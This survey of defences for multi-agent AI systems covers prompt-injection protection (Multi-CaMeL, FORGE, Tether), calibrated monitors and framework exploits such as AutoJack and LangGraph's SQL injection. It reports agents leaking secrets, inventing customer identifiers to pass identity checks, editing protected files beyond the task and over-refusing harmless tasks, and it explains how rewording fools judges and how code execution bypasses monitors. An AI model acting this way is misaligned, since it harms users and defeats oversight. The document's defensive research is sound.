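- **If A has a child,** some instruction makes A call the tool and then send the child a message that depends on the result. The child then plans from untrusted data.
- **If A has a parent,** the parent can ask A for the tool's result, then call A again with a message that depends on it. This time A itself plans from untrusted data.

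In the second case, rows that a database agent had just returned to its parent could hijack that agent, even though its planning model did not read them the first time.

The assumptions are reasonable for general-purpose agents, but the theorem shows only that at least one instruction exposes a planning model to untrusted data. It doesn't show how often real requests cause this exposure, or how often the model then follows the planted text. A developer could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by making the agents less flexible, for instance by allowing the orchestrator to send only messages from a fixed list.

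### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Multi-CaMeL, the defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, splits each request from a parent agent to a child agent into two parts. The "message" is a plain-language instruction that the child's planning model reads. The "variables" are named values that the child's program can fetch while it runs, without the planning model reading them.

In the applicant task, the message would tell the notification agent to send the supplied text to Julie on Slack, with the summary passed as a variable. The planted sentence would still reach the notification agent, but it would only become part of the Slack message to Julie.

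The parent's model has instructions to use the two channels correctly, but the defence does not depend on the model following them. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result. It also keeps each value's provenance attached as the value passes between agents, so security policies can apply to the whole team.

The restriction on messages gives the team control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the orchestrator's program, which determines every message it might send to its children. Those messages determine the children's programs, and so on down the tree. Untrusted data can still affect which branches of these programs run.

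The restriction to trees matters for AutoGen because its standard teams are group chats, although its agents-as-tools arrangement can form a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, peer-to-peer messages and cycles to future work.

### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents and added an orchestrator. In the office tasks, for example, one agent handles email, another the calendar and a third the shared files. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which gave 949 attacked runs for each model in each arrangement.

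The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the teams completed when nobody attacked them.

| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL on each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL on each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
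| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, five with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of these models, the confidence interval with multi-CaMeL overlaps the one without it. A difference of nine to zero would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they reuse the same tasks and attacks. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that all nine attacks worked through boundary laundering, which it is designed to prevent.

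The 0.2% is also not an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve against separately protected agents, because MultiAgentDojo's attacks come from a benchmark for single agents and were not written to exploit messages between agents.

Most of the 12.9% comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL added no security for that model on the benchmark, while task success fell by 20.6 percentage points. The guarantee may still be worth having, since participants in public competitions have successfully attacked every model tested.

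### Why planned agents finish fewer tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with protecting each agent separately, as modest. On MultiAgentDojo, the loss was one percentage point for Fable 5, but 13 points for GPT-4.1 and more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Fable 5's rates are hard to interpret because the model refused many harmless tasks. The published count is 52 of 97. This presumably includes any task refused in at least one arrangement, since the model completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate was 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of CaMeL.

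On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered success rates by an average of only 3.2 points more than separate protection did. Compared with using no CaMeL, it reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 79.5%, Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9% and GPT-4.1's from 81.2% to 48.2%. More capable models generally lose less, but Fable 5 was an exception.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a tool result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it has already written. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a child agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The parent's program accepted this data without checking it.

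A completed task can still be done badly. In one run that Peters-Gill and colleagues count as a completed task, the user asked the team to send two people feedback on their websites. Under multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator wrote praise for both sites into its program before any agent had visited them.

Planning ahead is even harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for these tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their system retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen before each step.

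### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the interpreter correctly tracks which data influenced each value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to do this. Suppose a program clears a flag if an account balance is low. If the flag stays set, the balance must be high. But CaMeL updates the flag's label only when the program changes the flag, so an unchanged flag still counts as public.

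Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter and inherits this gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software may therefore sometimes fail to enforce the restriction on messages. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information when it reruns failed programs, because each refusal by a security policy reveals something about the data. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids this leak.

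Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every step of a program updates the labels. They give a computer-checked proof that hidden inputs cannot affect the probabilities of what an observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers untrusted inputs, so it rules out some of the influence over which branch a program takes that control-flow integrity allows. A program can override the labels only through an explicit command, which reviewers can find and check.

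On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its security policies switched off.

### FORGE: a graph of possible influence

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which is designed to record possible influences on the agents' actions as they work and to check each action before it runs. The agents can still read data and change their plans as usual.

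FORGE treats every message, tool call and tool result as an event. It draws an arrow from one event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second. This can happen in three ways:

- The same agent or other component produced both events, one after the other.
- An agent received a message before producing the later event.
- A tool call produced a result, or an agent used that result in a later event.

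Influence also passes along chains of arrows. If two agents work at the same time without exchanging information, their events are not connected, even if the log lists one before the other. So if one agent reads a secret file, FORGE doesn't treat the other any differently.

Developers write policies in Datalog, a language of if–then rules over a database of facts. The main example blocks an outgoing message that depends on both untrusted input and secrets:

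- An event is "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event "has a secret" if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that has a secret.
- An action is denied if it sends something outside the organization, is tainted and has a secret.

Because the first two rules refer to themselves, they follow influence through any number of steps. Datalog evaluation over a finite set of facts terminates, so the monitor always reaches a decision.

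### The vendor document

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor. The run has seven events:

- v₀: A system message configures the agent.
- v₁: The user asks for the summary.
- v₂: The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document.
- v₃: The tool returns the document, which contains a planted instruction to send out internal data.
- v₄: The agent calls the tool again to read a sensitive internal file.
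- v₅: The tool returns the file.
- v₆: The agent tries to email an outside address.

The monitor receives the facts that v₃ is untrusted, v₅ is sensitive and v₆ is an external send. In the graph, v₆ depends on both v₃ and v₅, so it is tainted and has a secret. FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why. The same rule would have allowed the email if the agent had not read the internal file.

FORGE does not have to determine whether the planted instruction caused the email. In a similar test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent whose prompt forbade leaks still sent a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent leaked nothing in five trials under each of three policy settings, and it completed every harmless task.

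This policy would also apply to the applicant task, because the arrows pass through messages between agents. The planted row would taint the orchestrator's summary and everything the notification agent did with it. If the monitor had the right labels, it would block the email to the outside address and allow the Slack message to Julie. But if Julie were an outside recruiter, the policy would block the message to her too.

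### What FORGE has to trust

FORGE's guarantee holds for any model, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor before taking effect and the facts given to the monitor are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues therefore trust the code that connects FORGE to the agent framework, the software that records influence, and the monitor itself. They also assume that the policy correctly states what the user wants.

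FORGE's connecting code covers Langroid, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, but not AutoGen. A developer could add support for AutoGen by finding where it runs tool calls and records messages. FORGE would still miss network connections that an agent's code opened without using the framework or one of the web libraries FORGE monitors. It can also check an action against an incomplete graph if a monitored function starts several tasks at once.

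### FORGE's results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo test used GPT-4o working alone. Each arrangement went through five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. The table shows results with an additional defence that repeats the user's request after each set of tool results.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
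| Model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the policy from Fides | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two FORGE rows use the same monitor with different policies. The Fides policy blocks consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The provenance policy depends on details of the individual action, including whether the user asked for its effect and where the recipient's address came from. Agents finished nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy, with about the same security.

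AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when the monitor blocked the harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded these, the attack success rate was 0.3% under the Fides policy and 0.2% under the provenance policy. The remaining successes concerned the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

### FORGE with several agents

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on MALADE, a team of five agents that uses a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database to assess the effects of drugs. The policy required the agent that queried the database to obtain approval first, with a new approval for each session. The agent made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way, and FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

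This test involved no attacker. When FORGE blocked a query, it instructed the agent to call the approval tool repeatedly until the tool granted access. The result is evidence that FORGE can enforce a required step within a team and that agents can recover from a refusal, but it provides little evidence about whether the approval would keep out an agent that should not have access.

A second demonstration used OpenClaw, the program for personal agents. Palumbo and colleagues divided one assistant into four agents, which served the user, a manager, a project team and a client. The manager's agent asked when the user, Alex, was free. The first reply mentioned Alex's medical appointments and stress about work. One of the policy's conditions used a language model to check for such details, so FORGE blocked the reply, and the second attempt gave only the times.

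That condition is only as reliable as the model that judges it. Another rule, which needed no model's judgement, let project data reach the client only if the graph contained a vice-president's approval that led to the reply. The paper gives no failure rates for either rule.

### Tether: labels on files

Tether, which tries out each shell command in a sandbox before allowing it, applies similar ideas to single agents. Its state has three parts:

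- a label for the agent's context, which reflects the most sensitive and least trusted data the agent has read
- the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator
- labels for each file and network address, covering properties such as content and location

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, then runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label to the report. The agent never read the inventory, so its context is not labeled sensitive and it can still upload other public files.

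Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify two sets of claims. The first is about the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot override another rule's denial, and a blocked action leaves every label unchanged. The second consists of seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy in their tests, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. These guarantees hold for runs of any length.

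The proofs start from a list of abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". They do not cover the earlier step, in which Tether infers those actions from the operating system's records. Sistla and colleagues tested this step with randomly generated commands and with a model that tried to evade the monitor. The model's success rate was 40% against an early version and 0% after the researchers fixed the gaps it had found.

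On two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. The scope excluded background processes, database operations and attacks detectable only from the meaning of the text, such as harmful code written to a file the agent was allowed to edit. The researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks. They leave teams of agents to future work.

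### Over-blocking

FORGE and Tether both overestimate influence to avoid missing any. FORGE treats a model's reply as depending on every message in its input, because no one can reliably tell which messages influenced it. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether counts this as a case where data may have passed between them. When an agent searches all the files on a computer, Tether therefore treats the agent as having read the secret ones. Such reads caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

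Most of the other false alarms came from agents editing protected files when this was not part of the task. Users might want to know about those edits, so counting them as false alarms can make a monitor look more disruptive than it is.

CaMeL can track influence more precisely because its programs show which variables go into each call. Its main drawback is having to plan in advance, but its security policies can also block legitimate work. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, so their figures don't include this loss.

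The systems cannot be ranked by these results because the models, tasks and measures differed. FORGE's two policies can be compared more fairly because they were tested with the same monitor, model and tasks. The more detailed policy clearly blocked less legitimate work.

Over-blocking could be worse in an AutoGen group chat than in a tree of agents. Since every message goes to every agent, a single web page could taint everything the agents write afterwards. Filters that limit which messages each agent receives would reduce how far the taint spreads.

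### Reliance on correct labels

Multi-CaMeL needs few labels to maintain control-flow integrity because it keeps every tool result out of the message channel, regardless of who wrote it. But it treats everything in the user's request as trusted, including text the user has copied from elsewhere. It would treat a harmful link supplied by the user, like the one in Trail of Bits' demonstration, the same way.

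FORGE and Tether need someone to specify which sources are untrusted and which data are sensitive. If the vendor's document had no "untrusted" label, or the internal file had no "sensitive" label, FORGE's example policy would allow the email at v₆. Tether gives a default label to files that no rule mentions. In the inventory example the default is "public", so an agent could upload any secret file the developer forgot to list.

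Users are likely to notice a label that is too strict because it stops legitimate work, but a missing label doesn't, so it could go unnoticed until someone discovers the leak.

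## Guarantees that hold only with a stated probability

A label can show that an email draws on the applicant database, but not whether its wording reveals personal information. In Ray's payments example, a monitor can enforce the transfer cap exactly, but the rule against emailing personal information needs a judge, usually a language model, to assess the wording, and judges make mistakes. A developer can therefore promise only that no more than a stated share of runs will break such a rule.

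### Missed violations and false blocks

The judge gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the monitor blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of violations that the monitor allows, and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-block rate.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, to derive the lowest possible false-block rate for a given miss rate. The best rule blocks the actions whose visible features are most common among violations relative to harmless actions. No rule or combination of judges can do better with the same information. If a harmful email and a harmless one look the same to the monitor, adjusting the threshold will not separate them.

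More information can improve the best possible rule, but a particular judge may not use it. Ray wrote two versions of each of 123 tool calls, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or, in the unauthorized version, from a tool's output. A judge that ignored the source would rank the unauthorized version as riskier in 50% of pairs, counting each tie as half a pair. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored exactly 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

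### The calibrated certificate

Ray's certificate limits the miss rate without assuming that the judge is good. The developer collects n actions known to be violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down.

With 99 violations and a target of 10%, k is 10. A new violation is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. This method is called *conformal risk control*.

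The guarantee assumes that the collected violations and the future ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The 10% is an average over all the collections the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky collection can give a higher miss rate.

If k rounds down to 0, the monitor has to block everything. It misses nothing and meets the target, but Ray calls this certificate vacuous. Avoiding this at a 5% target requires at least 19 recorded violations. Even with enough violations, a weak judge may need a threshold so low that most harmless actions exceed it.

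Both problems appeared when Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. Each calibration used half the data, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so all 23 monitors blocked everything. With a 10% target, the monitor using Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test did not show that it met the target. Larger judges were not reliably better. The judges saw only the instructions, without the earlier steps of a run, so they might do better or worse in use.

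*CORA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate phones, had far more data, with 1,075 examples. At a 5% target, the rate of executed harm was 2.42%, and the monitor interrupted only about 10% of actions, so a calibrated monitor does not have to block nearly everything. The percentages are not directly comparable with Ray's, because *CORA*'s target concerns harm that takes place and Ray's concerns the share of violations missed.

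The certificate's usefulness depends on the quantity it controls. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which calibrates risk over whole runs, warns that the method will control the wrong thing if the risk score is poor. An average error rate can also hide serious errors. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), an agent that pays invoices can stay within its overall error limit while exceeding the limit for the recipient's account, so the method sets a separate limit for each type of field.

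### How risk accumulates over a run

Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of letting a violation through, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one violation in H steps is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴴ,

which is 9.6% for 10 steps, 39.5% for 50 and 63.4% for 100.

Independence is a strong assumption for agents, because planted text stays in the transcript and can affect many later steps. If the risk of a violation is 1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 50 steps could be anywhere from 1%, if all the violations fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. The chance of a violation over H steps is never more than H times the risk per step, whatever the dependence between steps.

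Ray's certificate uses this last bound, so it does not need independence. To keep the risk for a whole run below δ, the developer calibrates each step to a miss rate of δ/H. A 5% limit over 50 steps requires a miss rate of 0.1% per step, and the developer would need at least 999 recorded violations to avoid blocking everything.

This is cautious because it allows for a violation at every step. If one proposal in 20 is a violation and the judge misses 1% of those, the risk over 100 independent steps is 4.9%. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on complete runs and avoids dividing by H, but it requires recorded runs that are exchangeable with future ones, which is difficult to arrange if the recorded agent never had a monitor.

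### When blocking changes the agent's next step

After a monitor blocks an action, an agent may stop, ask the user or try another route. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a monitor. When a monitor blocks the first step, one system ends safely and the other may propose a new violation. No amount of data from unmonitored runs can distinguish the two systems, so they cannot, in general, show how much a monitor will have to block.

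Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs, partly to keep the agent's reactions out of their comparison. Replay is a fair way to compare how well monitors detect violations, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

Ray's live tests included those reactions. A Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters went through 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks under each of three conditions.

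| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The lenient monitor's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a monitor, yet the strict monitor blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes pair by pair. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict monitor, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient monitor, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call sometimes steered the agent into a different attack. But random variation may explain some of these cases, because 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded against the unmonitored agent the first time and 38 the second.

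*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the customer-service study in which agents rarely completed tasks safely, gives more direct evidence of how agents respond to being blocked. After at least one block, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks and almost none of the complex retail tasks. Agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. However, the checker was a language model, and after three rejected attempts the agent's last proposal ran anyway. The poor results are therefore weaker evidence about monitors that never let a rejected action run.

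### A bound for any agent behind the monitor

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid having to predict the agent's reactions by assuming the worst about them. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether an irreversible call has run. The answers form a reduced state that replaces the full transcript.
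2. A program counts in past logs how often each type of tool call led from one reduced state to another.
3. It puts a margin of error around the estimated probabilities, wide enough to contain all the true ones with, say, 95% confidence.
4. It calculates the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps.
5. It forbids actions in particular states until that probability falls below the developer's limit.

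The fourth step works backwards from the end of the run. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For every state in which the run is still going and no harm has occurred,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities q within the margin, of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

Here Vₖ(s) is the bound in state s with k steps left, and s′ ranges over the possible next states. The formula assumes the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action, so the bound holds for any agent, including one following planted instructions. It also adds up risk over the run without assuming that the steps are independent.

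If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, the program treats every listed outcome as possible, so it blocks more when data is missing. As with Ray's certificate, permitting nothing except stopping is always a solution, though a useless one.

**The reduced state and the action must be enough to determine the probabilities of the next state.** The rest of the transcript must not change them. For example, if the result of a deletion depended on whether a backup existed, the reduced state would have to record whether there was one. The method also assumes that the engineer has listed every possible outcome, that stopping is always safe, and that the environment responds the same way whichever agent acts.

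Baheri and Wei calculate how much a small departure from the main assumption can raise the bound. If the true probabilities for the same reduced state and action differ between transcripts by at most η, summed over all outcomes, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. With ten steps and η = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. A statistical test can reveal missing facts, but passing it doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient. When the researchers removed the fact recording the user's confirmation, the test found a problem in 4 of the 7 combinations of state and action that had enough data.

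The researchers first checked the bound in a small grid world, where they could calculate the true risk. One monitor had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. The bound held in all 200 further datasets, but in the first test the monitor forbade about half of the available combinations of state and action.

In a simulated file system, an agent had to obtain confirmation before writing to a protected folder. The 4,000 logged runs contained no harm. One monitor treated the estimated probabilities as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent caused harm every time under that monitor. The new method forbade only 4.2% of combinations, and the adversary never succeeded.

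The same monitor supervised one scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5 for 150 runs each, some with planted instructions. The share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% without the monitor, and none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe with it. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its least random setting, the monitor stopped all 31 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and left task completion at 55.3%. Task completion for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

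These models were small, and the environment had only a few tools, each with a short list of possible outcomes. Arbitrary Python code, such as the code that Magentic-One's terminal runs, has no such list. In a team of agents, the facts would also have to cover whatever the other agents could change.

### ProbGuard: predicting violations from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) also reduces the run to yes-or-no facts, but estimates what the agent will probably do instead of the worst it could do. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

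ProbGuard learns a *Markov chain*, a table of probabilities for moving from each state to the next. In the past runs, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of that change is about 17%. During a new run, ProbGuard uses the table to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, which the agent may ignore.

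In tests with a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the results depended heavily on the threshold and the response.

| Response | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn if safety is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt if safety is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt if safety is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At the strictest setting, at least 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. The warning preserved much more of the agent's usefulness.

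ProbGuard also tests its monitor on self-driving software that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the threshold that gave the longest warning also raised alarms in all the safe scenarios. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would be too late to act on.

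ProbGuard formally guarantees that, given enough runs, its estimated probability of safety is close to the true one. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, each household model would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The researchers used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not apply to their results. Even with enough runs, it would not cover a poor choice of facts.

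Newer evidence raises doubts about whether such monitors work because of their predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that use a language model to forecast consequences. With Qwen3.5-27B, the monitor raised a safety score on office-style tasks from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. Reversing the content of the forecasts raised the score further, to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Much of the apparent safety can therefore come from blocking actions, regardless of the forecast's content. Forecasts also became less reliable further ahead. These forecasters work differently from ProbGuard's Markov chain, but the ProbGuard paper reports no similar test with false predictions.

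### When an attacker or a new model changes the distribution

Ray's certificate fails if future violations no longer resemble the recorded ones. An attacker can cause this by changing the text given to the judge. When Ray added a short claim of prior approval to the violations, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The changes for the other three, including two Claude models, could have been due to chance.

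If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the risk for a run of H steps is at most δ + Hη. With a limit of δ = 5%, H = 10 steps and η = 2 percentage points, the bound is 25%. The developer could calibrate each step to δ/H − η to compensate, but here that is negative, so the monitor would have to block everything. Nobody yet has a method for verifying η against all possible rewordings.

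Changing the model can break the certificate even without an attacker, because the new model may make different kinds of mistakes. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured a comparable effect on text tasks such as question answering. Thresholds calibrated on one dataset exceeded the error limit on 14 of 16 transfers to another. Recalibration restores the certificate but may require more blocking. If a model's error rate is 24% and the limit is 10%, any method must withhold at least 15.6% of the model's outputs.

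ProbGuard has a similar problem. It can be applied to any agent, but it learns each table of probabilities from particular agents' past runs. Planted text or a new model can change the actual probabilities, and ProbGuard does not update the table while it runs. A developer would need to collect new runs after each change of model, and could not collect them in advance for an attack nobody had seen.

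The bound from Baheri and Wei still holds if the model is replaced or hijacked, because it already allows for the worst permitted choice at every step. But a change in the environment invalidates it. A software update, a new permission or an attacker who controls a tool's responses could alter the transition probabilities, and the old logs would then no longer match the system.

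## When the framework's own code can be bypassed

The bound from Baheri and Wei holds for any agent that can act only through the monitor. The guarantees for FORGE and the Airlock depend on the same condition. In 2026, security researchers described several ways to take over the computer that runs an agent framework, and a monitor of tool calls would have missed most of them. One was through AutoGen's prototyping tool.

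### Complete mediation

*Complete mediation* requires every route to an action to pass through the check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their principles for secure computer systems in 1975. In the applicant task, a monitor that checks every email and Slack message meets this requirement only if there is no other way to send data out. If the database could also export files to a web address, the monitor would have to check database queries too.

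A proof about tool calls cannot make up for a missing check. Ray's theorem, for example, covers only the actions that the monitor receives. If another program on the same computer emailed the applicant table to a stranger, the theorem would still be true and the monitor's log would show no violation.

An attacker who can run code inside the framework can avoid the monitor. If the monitor and its records are part of the same program, the attacker can also change them.

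### AutoJack

AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for building and testing AutoGen agents. In June 2026, Microsoft described a chain of weaknesses in it called AutoJack. If an agent on a developer's computer opened an attacker's web page, the page could start programs on that computer under the developer's account, without the developer approving anything.

The page did this through a local service that connects agents to outside tools. Some of those tools run as separate programs, so the service was able to start programs. It had three weaknesses:

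1. It relied on a check that connections came from a local address. This check is meant to keep out websites that a person visits, but Microsoft says a browser run by an agent on the same machine could pass it.
2. It had no authentication. Studio's login system skipped the service on the assumption that the service would do its own check, and it never did. Turning on login in the settings made no difference.
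3. It ran whatever command the connection request contained, with no list of permitted programs.

Microsoft demonstrated the attack with an agent that summarizes web pages. The agent opened a page as requested, a script on the page contacted the service, and Studio launched the Windows calculator as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program.

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. A browser normally tells the service which site a script came from, whether a person or an agent is using the browser, so the service should have rejected a script from an outside site. The demonstration was a local proof of concept, and the test page may have had a local address too. If so, the attack would be harder to carry out from an ordinary website than Microsoft's post suggests.

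The browsing agent is a confused deputy, but an attacker doesn't have to deceive its model, because the script runs when the browser loads the page. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection once the page was open.

The fix addressed the second and third weaknesses. Studio now keeps the settings for each new connection on the server, ignores commands in the connection request, and puts the service behind the normal login system. Microsoft describes Studio as a research prototype with defaults chosen for easy experimentation, and advises developers to run it only in an isolated environment.

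Exactly who was exposed is still unclear. Microsoft says the vulnerable service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and affected only developers who built Studio from the code on GitHub. Its researchers inspected the current release, 0.4.2.2, and did not find the service. However, a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists two pre-release builds as affected.

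Both accounts could be right about most users, because Python's standard installer normally skips pre-release versions unless someone asks for one. But if those builds were on PyPI, Microsoft's statement is too broad. Microsoft also says in its post that the gap in the login system is in "the version on PyPI". The released package may contain the exemption but not the service it exempts.

### LangGraph's saved state

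Frameworks save the state of a run so that it can resume after a pause or return to an earlier step. LangGraph does this with a component called a checkpointer. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes three flaws in the checkpointer, two of which an attacker could combine to run code on the server.

One of the two was an SQL injection, in which a program builds a database query from a user's text, and specially written text changes what the query does. LangGraph made this mistake with the field names in a search filter, so an attacker could make the SQLite database return a false record of a saved run. The other was unsafe deserialization. When LangGraph turned a saved record back into Python objects, the record could specify code to run. The third flaw was a similar injection in the version for Redis, another database.

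The flaws affected teams that hosted LangGraph themselves with SQLite or Redis and let users supply their own filter when looking up a run's history. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. Check Point, the security company where Porat works, points out that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication and advises developers to put their own in front of it.

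Porat's team reported the flaws on November 19, 2025. LangChain released a fix for the SQLite injection three weeks later, which was enough to block the chained attack. Fixes for the other two flaws followed in February and March 2026.

An attacker could use these flaws without any model choosing an action. They are ordinary web-application bugs, but they expose an unusually valuable server. Check Point says an attacker could reach many things through it, including the keys for the language model, every past conversation, customer records and internal networks.

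### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In the Semantic Kernel cases, the attack does go through a model. Microsoft (2026) explained in May how planted text could lead an agent to make a tool call that gave the attacker control of the computer.

One flaw in Semantic Kernel was in a search function. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for hotels in Paris and the agent calls the function with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel inserted that value into a line of Python code and ran the line to filter the hotels, so any code in the value would run too. The developers had anticipated this and blocked a list of dangerous names, but the researchers found useful names missing from the list. The new version allows only the types of expression and the functions on an approved list.

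This flaw was public before May. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, published the entry *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) on February 19, with the maximum severity score of 10.

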